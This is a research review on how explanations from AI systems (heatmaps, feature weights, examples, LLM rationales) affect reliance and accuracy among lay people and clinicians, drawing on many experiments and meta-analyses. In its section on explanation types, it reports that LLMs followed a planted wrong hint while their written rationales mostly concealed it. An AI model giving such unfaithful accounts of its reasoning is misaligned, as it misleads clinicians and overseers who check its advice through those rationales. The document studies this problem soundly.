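# How domain experts and lay people respond to explanations from AI systems

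## Explanations, kinds of expertise, and how reliance is measured

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is research on how to show people why an AI system gave a particular answer. An explanation is anything shown with the answer for that purpose, such as a colour overlay on an X-ray or a paragraph of reasoning under a suggested diagnosis. Much of this work is for professionals (clinicians, pilots, air traffic controllers, engineers) who receive advice from an AI system and remain responsible for the decision. Developers hope that people who see the reasons will know when to follow the advice and when to ignore it.

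Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested how AI explanations affected the diagnoses of 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The clinicians read descriptions of real patients with respiratory failure, looked at a chest X-ray, and saw an AI model's rating of whether the patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Half of them also saw a heatmap, a colour overlay marking the parts of the image that most influenced the model. Without AI, the clinicians diagnosed correctly about 73% of the time. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, a reasonably accurate model raised that figure by 2.9 percentage points without heatmaps and by 4.4 points with them. The researchers also deliberately built biased models, including one that rated pneumonia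 as highly likely in any patient aged 80 or over. The biased models lowered accuracy by 11.3 points, and the heatmaps did not reverse the loss, even though they clearly highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density.

Most experiments tested only lay people, so they cannot show whether experts and lay people respond differently. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments on whether people follow AI advice when they should, and 20 of them used lay users or crowd workers. It is therefore unclear which findings from lay participants carry over to domain experts, meaning people trained and working in the field to which the decision belongs. The answer may differ for whether experts follow the advice, whether they trust the system, and whether they make better decisions.

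### What an explanation shows

Heatmaps are the most common explanation in medical imaging. In the usual method, a program calculates how much the model's output would change if each pixel changed slightly, and colours the image accordingly. *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025) points out that the main limit of these maps is that they show where the model was sensitive but not what it found there. A bright patch over a lung could reflect fluid or a mark left by the scanner, and the user has to interpret it. In the Michigan study, this meant looking at highlighted bone and working out that the model was in effect estimating age.

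Feature weights apply the same idea to data that come as a list, such as age, blood pressure and test results. Each item gets a number for how far it pushed the output up or down. Two widely used methods are LIME, which fits a simple model to the system's behaviour on cases close to the one being explained, and SHAP, which divides the output among the inputs using a rule from game theory for sharing a payoff among players. Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, observe that such weights show which inputs were influential but not what association the model has learned. A large weight on "female" in a heart failure model might equally reflect biology or a history of doctors missing the disease in women.

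Other explanations work by example. A system can display past cases that resemble the present one, or a prototype, which is a typical example of a category. Nicolson and colleagues used a model of this type, which dates a pregnancy by matching parts of an ultrasound image to parts of its training images. The user learns which comparison the answer is based on and must judge whether the resemblance is medically relevant. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (Casolin, Salim and Newell, 2024) also classes counterfactuals as example-based explanations. A counterfactual shows how the input would have to differ for the output to change. For example, it might show that the system would not have suggested pneumonia if the white cell count had been lower. This comes close to what decision-makers want to know, since they often ask what would happen under a feasible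 intervention. Good counterfactuals are hard to produce for images because another model has to generate the altered picture and may produce one that no clinician would find plausible.

An LLM explanation is a rationale in plain language written by a large language model. It reads like a colleague's reasoning, which makes it both appealing and problematic. Afolabi and colleagues put 100 exam-style medical questions to three commercial models, then removed the material behind one stated reasoning step at a time and asked again. Only about 10% of the steps changed the answer when removed. This result alone does not prove the rationales false, because clinical questions contain redundant clues and a step can matter without being indispensable. A second test gave stronger evidence against the rationales. When the researchers added a hint naming a wrong option, the models chose that option in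 74% to 85% of cases. Two of the three almost never mentioned the hint in their rationales, and the third mentioned it about half the time. *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy*, a trade-press summary, reports that Spitzer and colleagues (2026) found radiologists diagnosed best with step-by-step reasoning, while a list of possible diagnoses made them more likely to follow wrong suggestions.

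These are usually local explanations, which justify one answer. A global explanation describes how the system works in general. *Examining the effect of explanation on satisfaction and trust* notes that physicians explain in both ways and also use similar cases, analogies and highlighted images. These formats are therefore not new to medicine, although a particular heatmap may be unfamiliar.

A confidence score ("pneumonia, 87%") is a borderline case of an explanation, because it helps users judge whether to believe the answer but gives no reason for it. Experimenters therefore usually put it in the comparison condition, unexplained AI, where users see the answer with or without a score. If only the group with explanations saw the score, experimenters couldn't tell whether the reasons or the number had changed users' decisions. The comparison with unexplained AI also matters because a good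 model improves many people's decisions by itself. In the Michigan study, most of the 4.4-point gain was available without any heatmap.

### Expertise in the domain, in the task and in AI

Expertise can mean at least three things: knowledge of the field, training in the exact task, or an understanding of how AI systems work. People often have one kind without another.

Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) separated domain expertise from task expertise in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*. All their participants were physicians and so domain experts. The radiologists were also task experts, because they train to read X-rays, while the internal and emergency medicine physicians had less specialised training in it. Domain experts can also lack task expertise in less obvious ways. Sonographers date a pregnancy by measuring the foetal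 head, but Nicolson and colleagues asked them to do it by eye, which they aren't trained to do.

Expertise in AI is distinct from domain expertise. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes domain experts from data analysts and data scientists, and describes what goes wrong when work passes between them. An engineer hands over a ranked list of influential variables and believes it is a sufficient explanation. The clinician or road-safety manager who receives it wants to know why one variable outranks another, what would happen if someone intervened, and whether the data hold up under all operating conditions, none of which the list shows.

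Each kind of knowledge supports a different check. People with task expertise can often judge the answer directly and may not need the explanation. People with domain knowledge can ask whether the stated reasons make sense. Knowledge of AI helps people interpret the explanation itself, for instance by recognising that a heatmap over bone is a sign of a shortcut rather than a subtle finding. Jabbour made a similar point about the Michigan clinicians, who had to understand both the explanation and what it was meant to convey.

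Different kinds of expertise are hard to separate in practice. In Gaube and colleagues' study, radiologists rated their own knowledge of AI higher than the other physicians did, and physicians who rated their knowledge higher also made more accurate diagnoses. A simple comparison of radiologists with the other physicians would therefore mix the effects of radiology expertise and AI knowledge. Gaube and colleagues measured AI knowledge separately and adjusted for it, though self-ratings are a rough measure.

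### Trust, reliance, compliance and performance

Trust is an attitude. Most XAI researchers use a definition from John Lee and Katrina See, who studied automation before the current wave of AI. They defined trust as the belief that an agent will help one reach one's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. Reliance is behaviour, specifically how much a system's advice changes what the user decides. Compliance is narrower and means following one particular recommendation. Performance is how good the final decision is, measured as the percentage correct or the size of the error.

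Researchers have often treated trust and reliance as interchangeable, and some papers call reliance a "behavioural measure of trust". *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022) objects that a questionnaire cannot capture what people do, and that behaviour is a poor guide to their attitudes. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023) go further in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, arguing that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance. For example, a physician with four minutes per patient may follow a system she distrusts, while another may think highly of the system but still overrule it because he is sure of his own reading.

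Trust and performance can also move in opposite directions in medicine. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review of studies with clinicians, includes one study in which explanations raised trust but worsened performance, and another in which they lowered trust but improved performance. In some of the studies, clinicians appropriately trusted the system less after it explained a wrong answer.

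Appropriate reliance means following the AI when it is right, or better than the user, and not otherwise. Overreliance means following it when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting it when it is right.

Reliance is easier to measure if researchers know what the user would have decided alone. A physician who diagnoses pneumonia after the AI has suggested it may have relied on the AI or may have thought so already. Many experiments therefore use a human-first procedure, in which participants commit to a judgement, see the advice, and may then revise. Raees and Papangelis found this procedure in 20 of their 22 studies. The table shows why the first judgement matters. One scoring method uses only the AI's advice and the final decision, while the other, which Schemmer and colleagues introduced in 2023, counts only the cases in which the advice could have corrected or misled the user.

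| First judgement | AI's advice | Final decision | Scored without the first judgement | Scored by Schemmer and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance | Not counted |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Appropriate | Not counted |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Underreliance | Refused good advice |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate | Took good advice |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance | Gave in to bad advice |
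| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate | Resisted bad advice |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Underreliance | Not counted |
| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate | Not counted |

The two methods differ most in the last row. When the task is easy and the AI system is good, nearly every case falls in this row, so people whom the advice never influenced get excellent reliance scores under the simpler method.

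*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) argues that reliance is hard even to conceive of unless the person has a prediction of their own. But Schoeffer and colleagues note that many workplaces are AI-first, showing the advice from the start, and that people who have committed to an answer may cling to it. A human-first experiment, in which people answer before seeing the advice, may therefore understate how much the same people would rely on the system at work.

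### Weight of advice

When the decision is a number, researchers can measure reliance by how far the user moves:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (AI estimate − first estimate)

Suppose a clinician looks at an ultrasound image and estimates that the pregnancy is at 200 days. The AI estimates 220, and the clinician settles on 213. The weight of advice is 13/20, or 0.65, because she moved 13 of the 20 days towards the AI's estimate. A value of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it completely. Negative values mean she moved away from it, and values above 1 mean she moved past it. The measure is undefined when the first estimate matches the AI's, because the denominator is zero, and erratic when the two are close. Nicolson and colleagues exclude cases in which the two estimates differ by less than a week.

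Weight of advice doesn't measure whether the advice was correct. If the pregnancy was really at 218 days, the clinician was right to move towards the AI's estimate. If it was at 205, her first estimate was off by 5 days and the AI's by 15, so the same 0.65 is overreliance. Nicolson and colleagues therefore also score each case by whether the user moved towards the AI and whether the AI had been closer to the truth than the user. They acknowledge that this score measures whether moving was justified, not whether it helped. If the true age was 209 days, the clinician's first estimate was off by 9 days and the AI's by 11, so the case counts as overreliance even though her final estimate was off by only 4.

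### Accuracy when the AI is right and when it is wrong

For decisions that are simply right or wrong, one piece of arithmetic connects reliance with performance. Let *q* be the AI's accuracy, *R* the user's accuracy on cases where the AI is right, and *W* the user's accuracy on cases where it is wrong. Then

accuracy with AI = *q* × *R* + (1 − *q*) × *W*

This is an identity, so it holds regardless of the user's psychology. It doesn't require an initial judgement from the user, so it applies to both AI-first and human-first experiments. Overreliance shows up as a low *W* and underreliance as a low *R*.

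How often people follow an AI's advice is, by itself, a poor measure of how well they rely on it. Schoeffer and colleagues give the example of a user who makes ten yes-or-no decisions with an AI system that is right on seven of them, and who follows its advice seven times. If the user follows the seven correct recommendations, *R*, *W* and final accuracy are all 100%. If the user instead follows all three wrong recommendations and only four of the correct ones, *W* is zero and final accuracy is 40%.

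An explanation can also raise average accuracy while making users worse at catching the AI's errors. Suppose an AI system is right 80% of the time and that, without explanations, users are right on 80% of the cases it gets right (*R*) and 50% of those it gets wrong (*W*). Their average accuracy is 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 50 = 74%. If an explanation makes all of the AI's advice more convincing, so that *R* rises to 90% and *W* falls to 30%, average accuracy becomes 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 30 = 78%. The average rises by four points because users follow the AI more often and it is usually right, not because they have become better at judging its advice. They now catch only 30% of its errors, down from 50%. If the same system is later used on unfamiliar patients and its accuracy drops to 50%, users will be right 60% of the time with the explanation and 65% without it. In this example, the explanation improves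 average accuracy only if the AI is right more than two thirds of the time.

An experiment that reports only the average cannot distinguish this from real discernment, in which *R* rises and *W* holds steady or rises. An experiment that uses only correct advice, as Gaube and colleagues' did, cannot distinguish them either, because it measures *R* but not *W*. The Michigan study is more informative because its biased models exposed clinicians to systematic errors, and the heatmaps failed against those errors.

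### Three views of what experts do

Researchers disagree about how explanations affect *R* and *W* when the user is an expert. Some think explanations persuade experts much as they persuade everyone else, so experts accept more right advice and more wrong advice. Others think experts check an explanation against what they know and reject the advice when the reasons are bad. The US Food and Drug Administration's call for developers to let clinicians review a model's logic rests on this hope. A third group thinks experts need better support than a recommendation with reasons, whether that means stronger evidence that the system works or tools that help them reach their own judgement.

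## What experiments with lay participants found

The view that explanations persuade experts just as they persuade everyone else starts from experiments on lay people, mostly online workers paid a few dollars to take part. The same experiments have led to competing accounts of why explanations fail and provide some evidence on when explanations work.

### Three early experiments

By 2020, several researchers had shown that people make better decisions with an AI system that explains its answers than they do alone. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that, in the studies they compared, the AI alone did better than the person and the AI together. In one study, people working alone spotted fake hotel reviews 51% of the time, the AI 87%, and people with the AI's help about 75%. Explanations could therefore have raised people's scores merely by making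 them agree with the AI more often.

Bansal and colleagues therefore used AI systems about as accurate as their participants. Crowd workers classified 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews as positive or negative, or answered 20 logic questions from the US law school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the questions. One group worked alone, another saw the AI's answer with a confidence score, and the rest also saw an explanation. Each group had about 100 people. For the reviews, the explanation highlighted the words that had most influenced the model. No program could produce a sensible explanation for the logic questions, so the researchers adapted short arguments from a prep book.

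On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time. Seeing the AI's answer and confidence score raised this to 89%, which was also better than the AI alone. When highlighted words were added, accuracy was 88%. Explanations made no significant difference to average accuracy on this task or the other two. Highlights that a researcher had chosen by hand did no better than the program's.

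The unchanged average came from two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the law questions, explaining the AI's preferred answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. This is the main evidence that explanations persuade without informing, but it is weaker than its influence suggests. Bansal and colleagues gave no significance test for the split, and on the book reviews the explanation instead raised accuracy on the AI's errors by about 5%. Most people could see the AI's mistakes on the book reviews themselves, and the researchers suspect that participants learned early to discount its advice.

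If people accept explained advice without examining it, one remedy is to make them think first. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this on 199 online workers. Participants looked at photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI suggested replacements and listed the carbohydrate saving and flavour match for each, but in a quarter of the meals it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrates. Some participants saw the advice immediately. Others had to make their own choice, wait 30 seconds or click a button before they saw it. Buçinca and colleagues call these three requirements cognitive forcing, a term from medicine, where checklists and diagnostic time-outs serve the same purpose.

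When the AI was wrong about which ingredient to remove, people who saw its advice immediately followed it 64% of the time, compared with 48% in the cognitive forcing groups. Forcing therefore helped, but people still did far worse than those without AI, who picked the right ingredient on the same meals 49% of the time, compared with 27% under forcing and 8% with immediate advice. Forcing did not improve accuracy across all meals, which was 57% with forcing and 56% with immediate advice. By the formula in the previous section, those figures imply that forcing lowered accuracy on the meals the AI got right from about 72% to about 67%, so participants also lost some of the benefit of good advice.

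Every group that received advice in this experiment also received explanations, so the results show that explained advice can mislead people badly, but not that unexplained advice would have misled them less. The evidence that participants disliked having to think is weaker than the paper's abstract implies. They rated the forcing designs as more complex, but their ratings of trust and preference were not significantly lower. Buçinca and colleagues did find that people who liked and trusted the system they had used more tended to do worse when it was wrong.

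Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, asked whether people fail to check an AI's answers because checking isn't worth the effort. Across five studies, 731 participants had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI named an exit and was right 80% of the time, about as often as people were. Its explanation was a route drawn on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could catch the mistake.

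The drawn route reduced overreliance and made people more accurate in the largest mazes, which were grids of 50 by 50 squares, but it did not reduce overreliance in small or medium ones. Tracing a line through a large maze is much quicker than solving it unaided. When the researchers instead gave the route as a list of directions ("left, up, right"), which people had to map onto the maze step by step, overreliance was no lower than with no explanation. When they coloured the route blue from the point where it crossed a wall, overreliance fell to zero, though only 15 people saw that version. People also followed fewer wrong answers when a correct maze earned them 50 cents rather than one.

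### Why people accept explained advice

One proposed reason is that people treat the fact that a system gives reasons as a sign of competence, whatever the reasons are. Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues tested a version of this idea in *Unveiling the hidden layer* (2026), with 200 people who classified prices with an AI's help. Explanations made the system seem more transparent. People who found it more transparent were, other things being equal, less likely to abandon a correct judgement for wrong advice. But they also thought the AI more competent and held it more responsible for the outcome, and people who felt that way gave in to wrong advice more often. The researchers controlled who saw explanations but not who trusted the system, so all but the first of these findings are correlations.

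The maze results are some evidence against this account. If the mere presence of an explanation signalled competence, the written directions should have increased overreliance, but they left it unchanged.

A second account is that people rarely make the effort to check. Buçinca and colleagues argue that people handle most AI advice with fast, intuitive thinking, not slow, deliberate thinking. Users mostly apply a rule of thumb about when to follow the system, rather than weighing each explanation as developers assume. The success of cognitive forcing fits this account, since it changed how people made the decision without changing the explanation.

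Vasconcelos and colleagues accept that people often avoid effort but deny that this is a fixed habit. In their account, people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit of being right. An explanation helps if checking it is much easier than doing the task, and it makes no difference if checking takes about as much effort as the task. In many earlier experiments, the effort was about the same. For instance, reading an AI's argument about a passage takes about as long as reading the passage.

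Other experiments found that explanations helped least with difficult decisions, although this account seems to predict that they would help most. In one, from Zhang's doctoral thesis *Using Imperfect AI to Support High-Stakes Decisions* (2025), 200 people read short biographies and decided, with AI advice, what each person's profession was. Feature-based explanations reduced overreliance on the AI for easy biographies, but they became less effective as the biographies got harder and tended to increase overreliance for the hardest ones. A smaller experiment used brain recordings from 34 people to measure mental workload during an image recognition task. People again relied on the AI less appropriately when the decision was difficult, and explanations had no significant effect.

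The two sets of results are compatible because the explanations were of different kinds. A route through a maze proves the answer, because even someone who could never have found the exit can confirm that the line crosses no walls. Showing which words in a biography influenced the model offers no such proof, and readers must already have some idea of the answer to judge whether the model responded to the right things. Most explanations that professionals see, including heatmaps and feature weights, are of this second kind, so whether they make checking easier depends on what the user already knows.

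Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, observed this directly by asking 26 people to think aloud while they made decisions with an AI. Participants overruled the AI when they had a strong view of the answer, when the explanation gave weight to something they considered irrelevant, or when they spotted a limit to what the AI could know. Feature-based explanations led them to follow wrong advice. They did better when shown two similar past cases with the AI's answer and the true outcome, and were then more accurate than both the AI and their own unaided performance. Most participants used machine learning often, so they were not typical lay people, and 26 is a small sample for comparing accuracy. The study is more useful for understanding how people catch errors, since all three reasons for overruling the AI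 draw on knowledge that an expert should have more of.

### Explanations from language models

LLM explanations can be as fluent for wrong answers as for right ones. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave high-school graduates difficult science and mathematics problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, along with a model's answers, and asked whether each answer was correct. Half were wrong. The researchers chose problems that participants could follow but mostly could not solve, so that the explanation would matter. Participants were in five groups of 25.

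| What participants saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60% | 54% |
| Answer and the model's full reasoning | 75% | 54% |
| Answer and a summary of that reasoning | 66% | 51% |
| Answer and an argument in its favour | 74% | 58% |
| Answer and arguments for and against it | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues' figures do not support their conclusion that the model's reasoning and one-sided arguments increase "false trust", the share of accepted answers that are wrong. False trust was 47% among people who saw only the answer, and between 41% and 44% in every group that saw an explanation. The one-sided argument comes closest to pure persuasion, since people accepted more right and more wrong answers, but the increase was much larger for right ones. Arguments on both sides look best, because people accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones.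 However, each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so differences of four or seven points could easily be due to chance, and the researchers give no significance tests with these figures.

Participants' ratings of the explanations were a poor guide to how the explanations had been produced. They rated the one-sided arguments most helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, although a different model had written those arguments after the AI answered. They rated the AI's actual reasoning least helpful.

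Palod and colleagues also cite a 2025 experiment by Kim and colleagues that used general knowledge questions and fits the older pattern more closely. LLM explanations made people rely more on the model's answers, both right and wrong. Sources and visible inconsistencies made them rely less on the wrong ones.

### What the meta-analyses find

Experiments differ so much in task and design that the average across them is informative. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined the results of 27 articles on classification tasks. People who had AI with explanations did better than people who had no AI. Explanations added only a small gain over AI without explanations, in a comparison that included 7,706 participants. This gain may be overestimated, because studies with a higher risk of bias reported larger gains. The type of explanation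 (feature weights, examples or counterfactuals) made no significant difference by itself.

Other meta-analyses compare how well people and AI systems perform together with how well each performs alone. They report results as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages measured in standard deviations. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined more than 100 experiments and found that people with AI did worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.23). The losses were in decision tasks. Combining them brought gains when people were better than the AI and losses when the AI was better. According to Big Medium's blog post *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful*, which quotes the paper, explanations and confidence scores had no effect on how well the combination worked.

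Those experiments mostly used older kinds of AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and code 420 papers. The overall result was much the same. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (*g* = −0.35). This time, experiments in which the AI gave explanations showed larger gains over people working alone. But the experiments also varied in their tasks and systems, and the comparison does not test explained against unexplained AI, so Haag's small gain remains the better estimate of what explanations add.

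The 2026 analysis also found that crowd workers gained less from AI than other participants did, so results from crowd workers may not apply to everyone. The other participants were not necessarily experts.

### Does the design of the experiments cause overreliance?

Experiments with lay participants tend to use artificial tasks, low stakes, frequent AI errors and long series of near-identical decisions. Each of these could affect how much people rely on the AI, so some of the overreliance may result from the experimental design.

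Researchers choose artificial tasks deliberately. Vasconcelos and colleagues used mazes because they wanted a task that needed no special knowledge, but they acknowledge that few people will ever solve mazes with an AI outside a laboratory. Bansal and colleagues warn that their results may not extend to high-stakes fields with expert users. Tasks that anyone can do also leave out the knowledge that professionals would use to check an explanation.

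Stakes clearly affect how participants respond. Bansal and colleagues paid participants five cents for each correct review, plus a bonus for high overall accuracy. Buçinca and colleagues excluded 49 of their 260 recruits for repeatedly choosing ingredients that were not on the plate. The maze experiment, in which a larger reward reduced overreliance, is the most direct evidence that low pay increases it. But the drawn route also reduced overreliance in that study, so an easily checked explanation helps even when people have something at stake.

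Frequent errors could bias the results in either direction. The AI was wrong on 16% of the reviews in Bansal and colleagues' experiment, 20% of the mazes, 25% of the meals and half of the exam problems. These error rates may make persuasive explanations look worse for average accuracy than they would with a better system. But people who keep seeing mistakes may also become wary, as participants seem to have done with the book reviews. People who work with a system that rarely fails have fewer mistakes to learn from and might miss a larger share of them.

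Experiments on overreliance typically ask for 20 to 50 decisions in a row, long enough for people to get bored and stop checking. To test the effect of repetition, Zhang and colleagues had 47 people classify 50 biographies, either in one sitting or in ten sessions of five, taken at times they chose and at least an hour apart. In both groups, people decided faster and followed more wrong advice as they went on. This partly supports the objection that long experiments produce more overreliance than short ones would, but frequent breaks did not prevent the increase. The researchers suggest that familiarity with a system may increase overreliance, so the problem could be worse for professionals who use the same system every day. With only 47 participants, the experiment cannot rule out that the breaks helped a little.

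### Findings to test on experts

The lay experiments leave six findings whose transfer to domain experts is open:

- Explanations can make people more likely to accept the AI's advice when it is wrong as well as when it is right, though not on every task.
- They improve average accuracy only slightly beyond what unexplained AI achieves.
- They reduce overreliance when checking the explanation is much easier than making the decision unaided.
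- When an explanation only shows what influenced the model, it helps with easy decisions and may do harm on the hardest.
- They can raise trust in the AI's competence without making people better at judging its advice.
- Making people think before they accept explained advice reduces overreliance, at the cost of some good advice.

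## First view: explanations persuade experts as they persuade everyone

Professionals face many of the pressures that lead lay people to accept explained advice. A hospital physician may have only a few minutes for each patient, and checking an AI's reasons takes some of that time. Clinicians can rarely check an explanation as quickly as lay participants could check a route drawn through a maze. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to automated advice more when it is harder to verify independently. In interviews for *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, general practice trainees in Germany said that having few colleagues at hand raised the risk of accepting a language model's suggestions unchecked. Some found its fluent answers persuasive, and three recalled a case in which its output might have influenced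 them too strongly.

Expertise could even make a wrong answer more convincing. Suppose an AI system suggests pneumonia and points to a hazy patch at the base of the right lung. A radiologist can see that the patch is there, which may make pneumonia more believable even if the patch is fluid from heart failure. A lay person couldn't check this, so the explanation would reassure them less.

If this view is right, explanations should make experts agree with the AI more often, both when it is right and when it is wrong. In the earlier formula, *R* should rise and *W* should fall. Experts could still be far more accurate than lay people, because the view is about how explanations change people's decisions, not how accurate those decisions are without explanations.

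Discussions of this view often merge the claim that wrong advice harms experts with the claim that explaining the wrong advice makes the harm worse. Researchers can test the first claim by comparing wrong advice with no advice. To test the second, they have to give experts the same wrong advice with and without an explanation, which far fewer experiments do.

### Wrong advice harms experts

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust in the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3%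 and 45.5%. These gaps overstate the harm because they compare wrong suggestions with right ones, not with unaided reading, but even the most experienced radiologists followed many wrong suggestions.

In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, physicians treated simulated patients whom an AI system had sorted by sensitivity to a drug. Most gave more doses to patients whom the system had wrongly labelled highly sensitive, and judged the drug more effective in those patients. Their opinion of the AI's reliability made no difference. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026), 59 nurses and 9 physicians accepted half of the wrong recommendations from a language model, even though they learned after each case whether the advice had been correct.

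None of these researchers compared advice with and without explanations, so their results support only the claim that wrong advice harms experts' judgments. The Michigan experiment, described at the start, also supports this claim, because biased models lowered clinicians' accuracy even without heatmaps.

### Do explanations make the harm worse?

The Michigan experiment tested this directly by randomly assigning 231 clinicians to see the AI's ratings alone and 226 to see them with heatmaps. Each clinician judged two patients without AI and six with it, and the model was biased for three of those six. The biased models lowered accuracy by 9.1 points with heatmaps and 11.3 points without them. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 2.7 points worse with heatmaps to 7.2 points better. The result is therefore compatible with a small harm from the heatmaps but hard to reconcile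 with a large one. In its headline, the University of Michigan correctly wrote that biased AI could fool clinicians "despite explanations", rather than because of them.

*How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues, 2021) reports another experiment that included recommendations without explanations, this time for antidepressants. The participants were 220 US clinicians who prescribed these drugs, nearly 90% of them psychiatrists. Each chose a drug for 17 fictional patients with depression, five without advice and twelve with a recommendation that supposedly came from a machine learning model. A third of the recommendations were wrong. Five senior specialists had rated the drugs for each patient, and clinicians scored 1 for a best choice, 0.5 for a fair one and 0 for a poor one.

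Each recommendation came with either no explanation or one of three kinds. The first was a placebo, a sentence saying only that the recommendation was based on the patient's diagnostic codes. The second, a feature-based explanation, listed four items from the patient's history that had contributed to the prediction. The third gave relevant prescribing rules, such as preferring a sedating drug for a patient with insomnia.

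| Explanation | Average score, right recommendation | Average score, wrong recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Placebo | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Features of the patient's history | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Prescribing rules | 0.390 | 0.327 |

Without any recommendation, the average score was 0.357. Wrong recommendations significantly lowered it to 0.299 across all four kinds of explanation. Correct recommendations did not significantly raise it.

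Jacobs and colleagues conclude that explanations can make overreliance worse, because the score for wrong advice with feature-based explanations was significantly below the baseline. But that comparison combines the effect of the wrong advice with the effect of the explanation. Wrong advice scored 0.262 with the features and 0.298 with no explanation, and the confidence intervals for those scores overlap widely. If the features had made advice more convincing in general, clinicians should also have followed right advice more often, but their scores for right advice were almost the same with the features (0.397) as without them (0.394). The placebo had no clear effect either, so there is little sign that psychiatrists accept advice simply because it comes with a reason.

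The low baseline also makes it harder to detect how an explanation changed anyone's mind. Experienced prescribers agreed only moderately with the specialists' ratings, perhaps because several antidepressants can suit the same patient. The design adds to the problem, because a clinician could ignore a wrong first recommendation and pick a better drug from the five alternatives shown with it.

Clinicians who reported more familiarity with machine learning followed the advice less often and were slightly less accurate. Those who called themselves extremely familiar with it followed the recommendation 5% of the time, compared with 34% of the time for those with no familiarity. Resisting persuasion therefore differs from judging advice well, because a person who ignores nearly all advice also misses the good advice.

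In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) provide the clearest support for the claim that explanations add to the harm. They recruited 85 doctors and medical students who were trained to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each participant judged 80 X-rays, 20 in each of four conditions: the AI's suggestion alone, with a heatmap, with a written explanation, or with both. The AI suggested one finding per image and was right 70% of the time. Written explanations led to significant overreliance, and adding a heatmap reduced it. The combination was the most useful of the three kinds of explanation.

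This experiment varied the explanation but kept the same underlying image model, so it tests the persuasive effect of text more directly than most. It also offered a better financial incentive than many lay experiments, with double pay for participants in the top fifth. However, the sample mixed practising doctors with students, and Kayser and colleagues chose people who knew enough to question the AI but might still need its help. Specialists who can read the X-ray confidently may have less reason to accept the text.

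### Pointing to a region or comparing with another case

In 2022, researchers led from Johns Hopkins University tested whether the type of explanation affected how readily physicians followed advice on chest X-rays. They recruited 132 radiologists and 88 physicians who worked in internal or emergency medicine. Three quarters of the 220 were residents, qualified doctors still in specialist training. Each physician examined eight X-rays and, for each one, saw a diagnosis suggested by a simulated AI, then accepted, edited or rejected it. Six of the eight suggestions were correct.

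One group of physicians saw a box around the part of the X-ray that supposedly supported the AI's diagnosis. The other saw the patient's X-ray beside a typical example of the suggested condition. When the AI was right, physicians were correct 92.8% of the time with boxes and 85.3% with comparison images, a significant difference. When it was wrong, they were correct 23.6% of the time with boxes and 26.1% with comparison images, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

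These figures fit the persuasion view in that *R* is higher and *W* slightly lower, but the gain in *R* is much larger and more certain than the loss in *W*. At face value, the two differences imply that boxes would give better average accuracy than comparison images with any AI system that is right more than a quarter of the time. The gain also does not have to come from persuasion, because a box can help a physician find an abnormality that is easy to miss. When the advice was correct, 64% of physicians who saw a box diagnosed a rib fracture, compared with 46% of those who saw a comparison image.

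The researchers also measured what they called "simple trust", meaning how quickly a physician's final diagnosis aligned with the AI's advice. It was higher with boxes whether the advice was right or wrong, so they warned that boxes might increase overreliance. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the measure divides agreement by the time spent on the advice, and a box takes less time to look at than a second X-ray does. Physicians could score higher without accepting any more wrong diagnoses.

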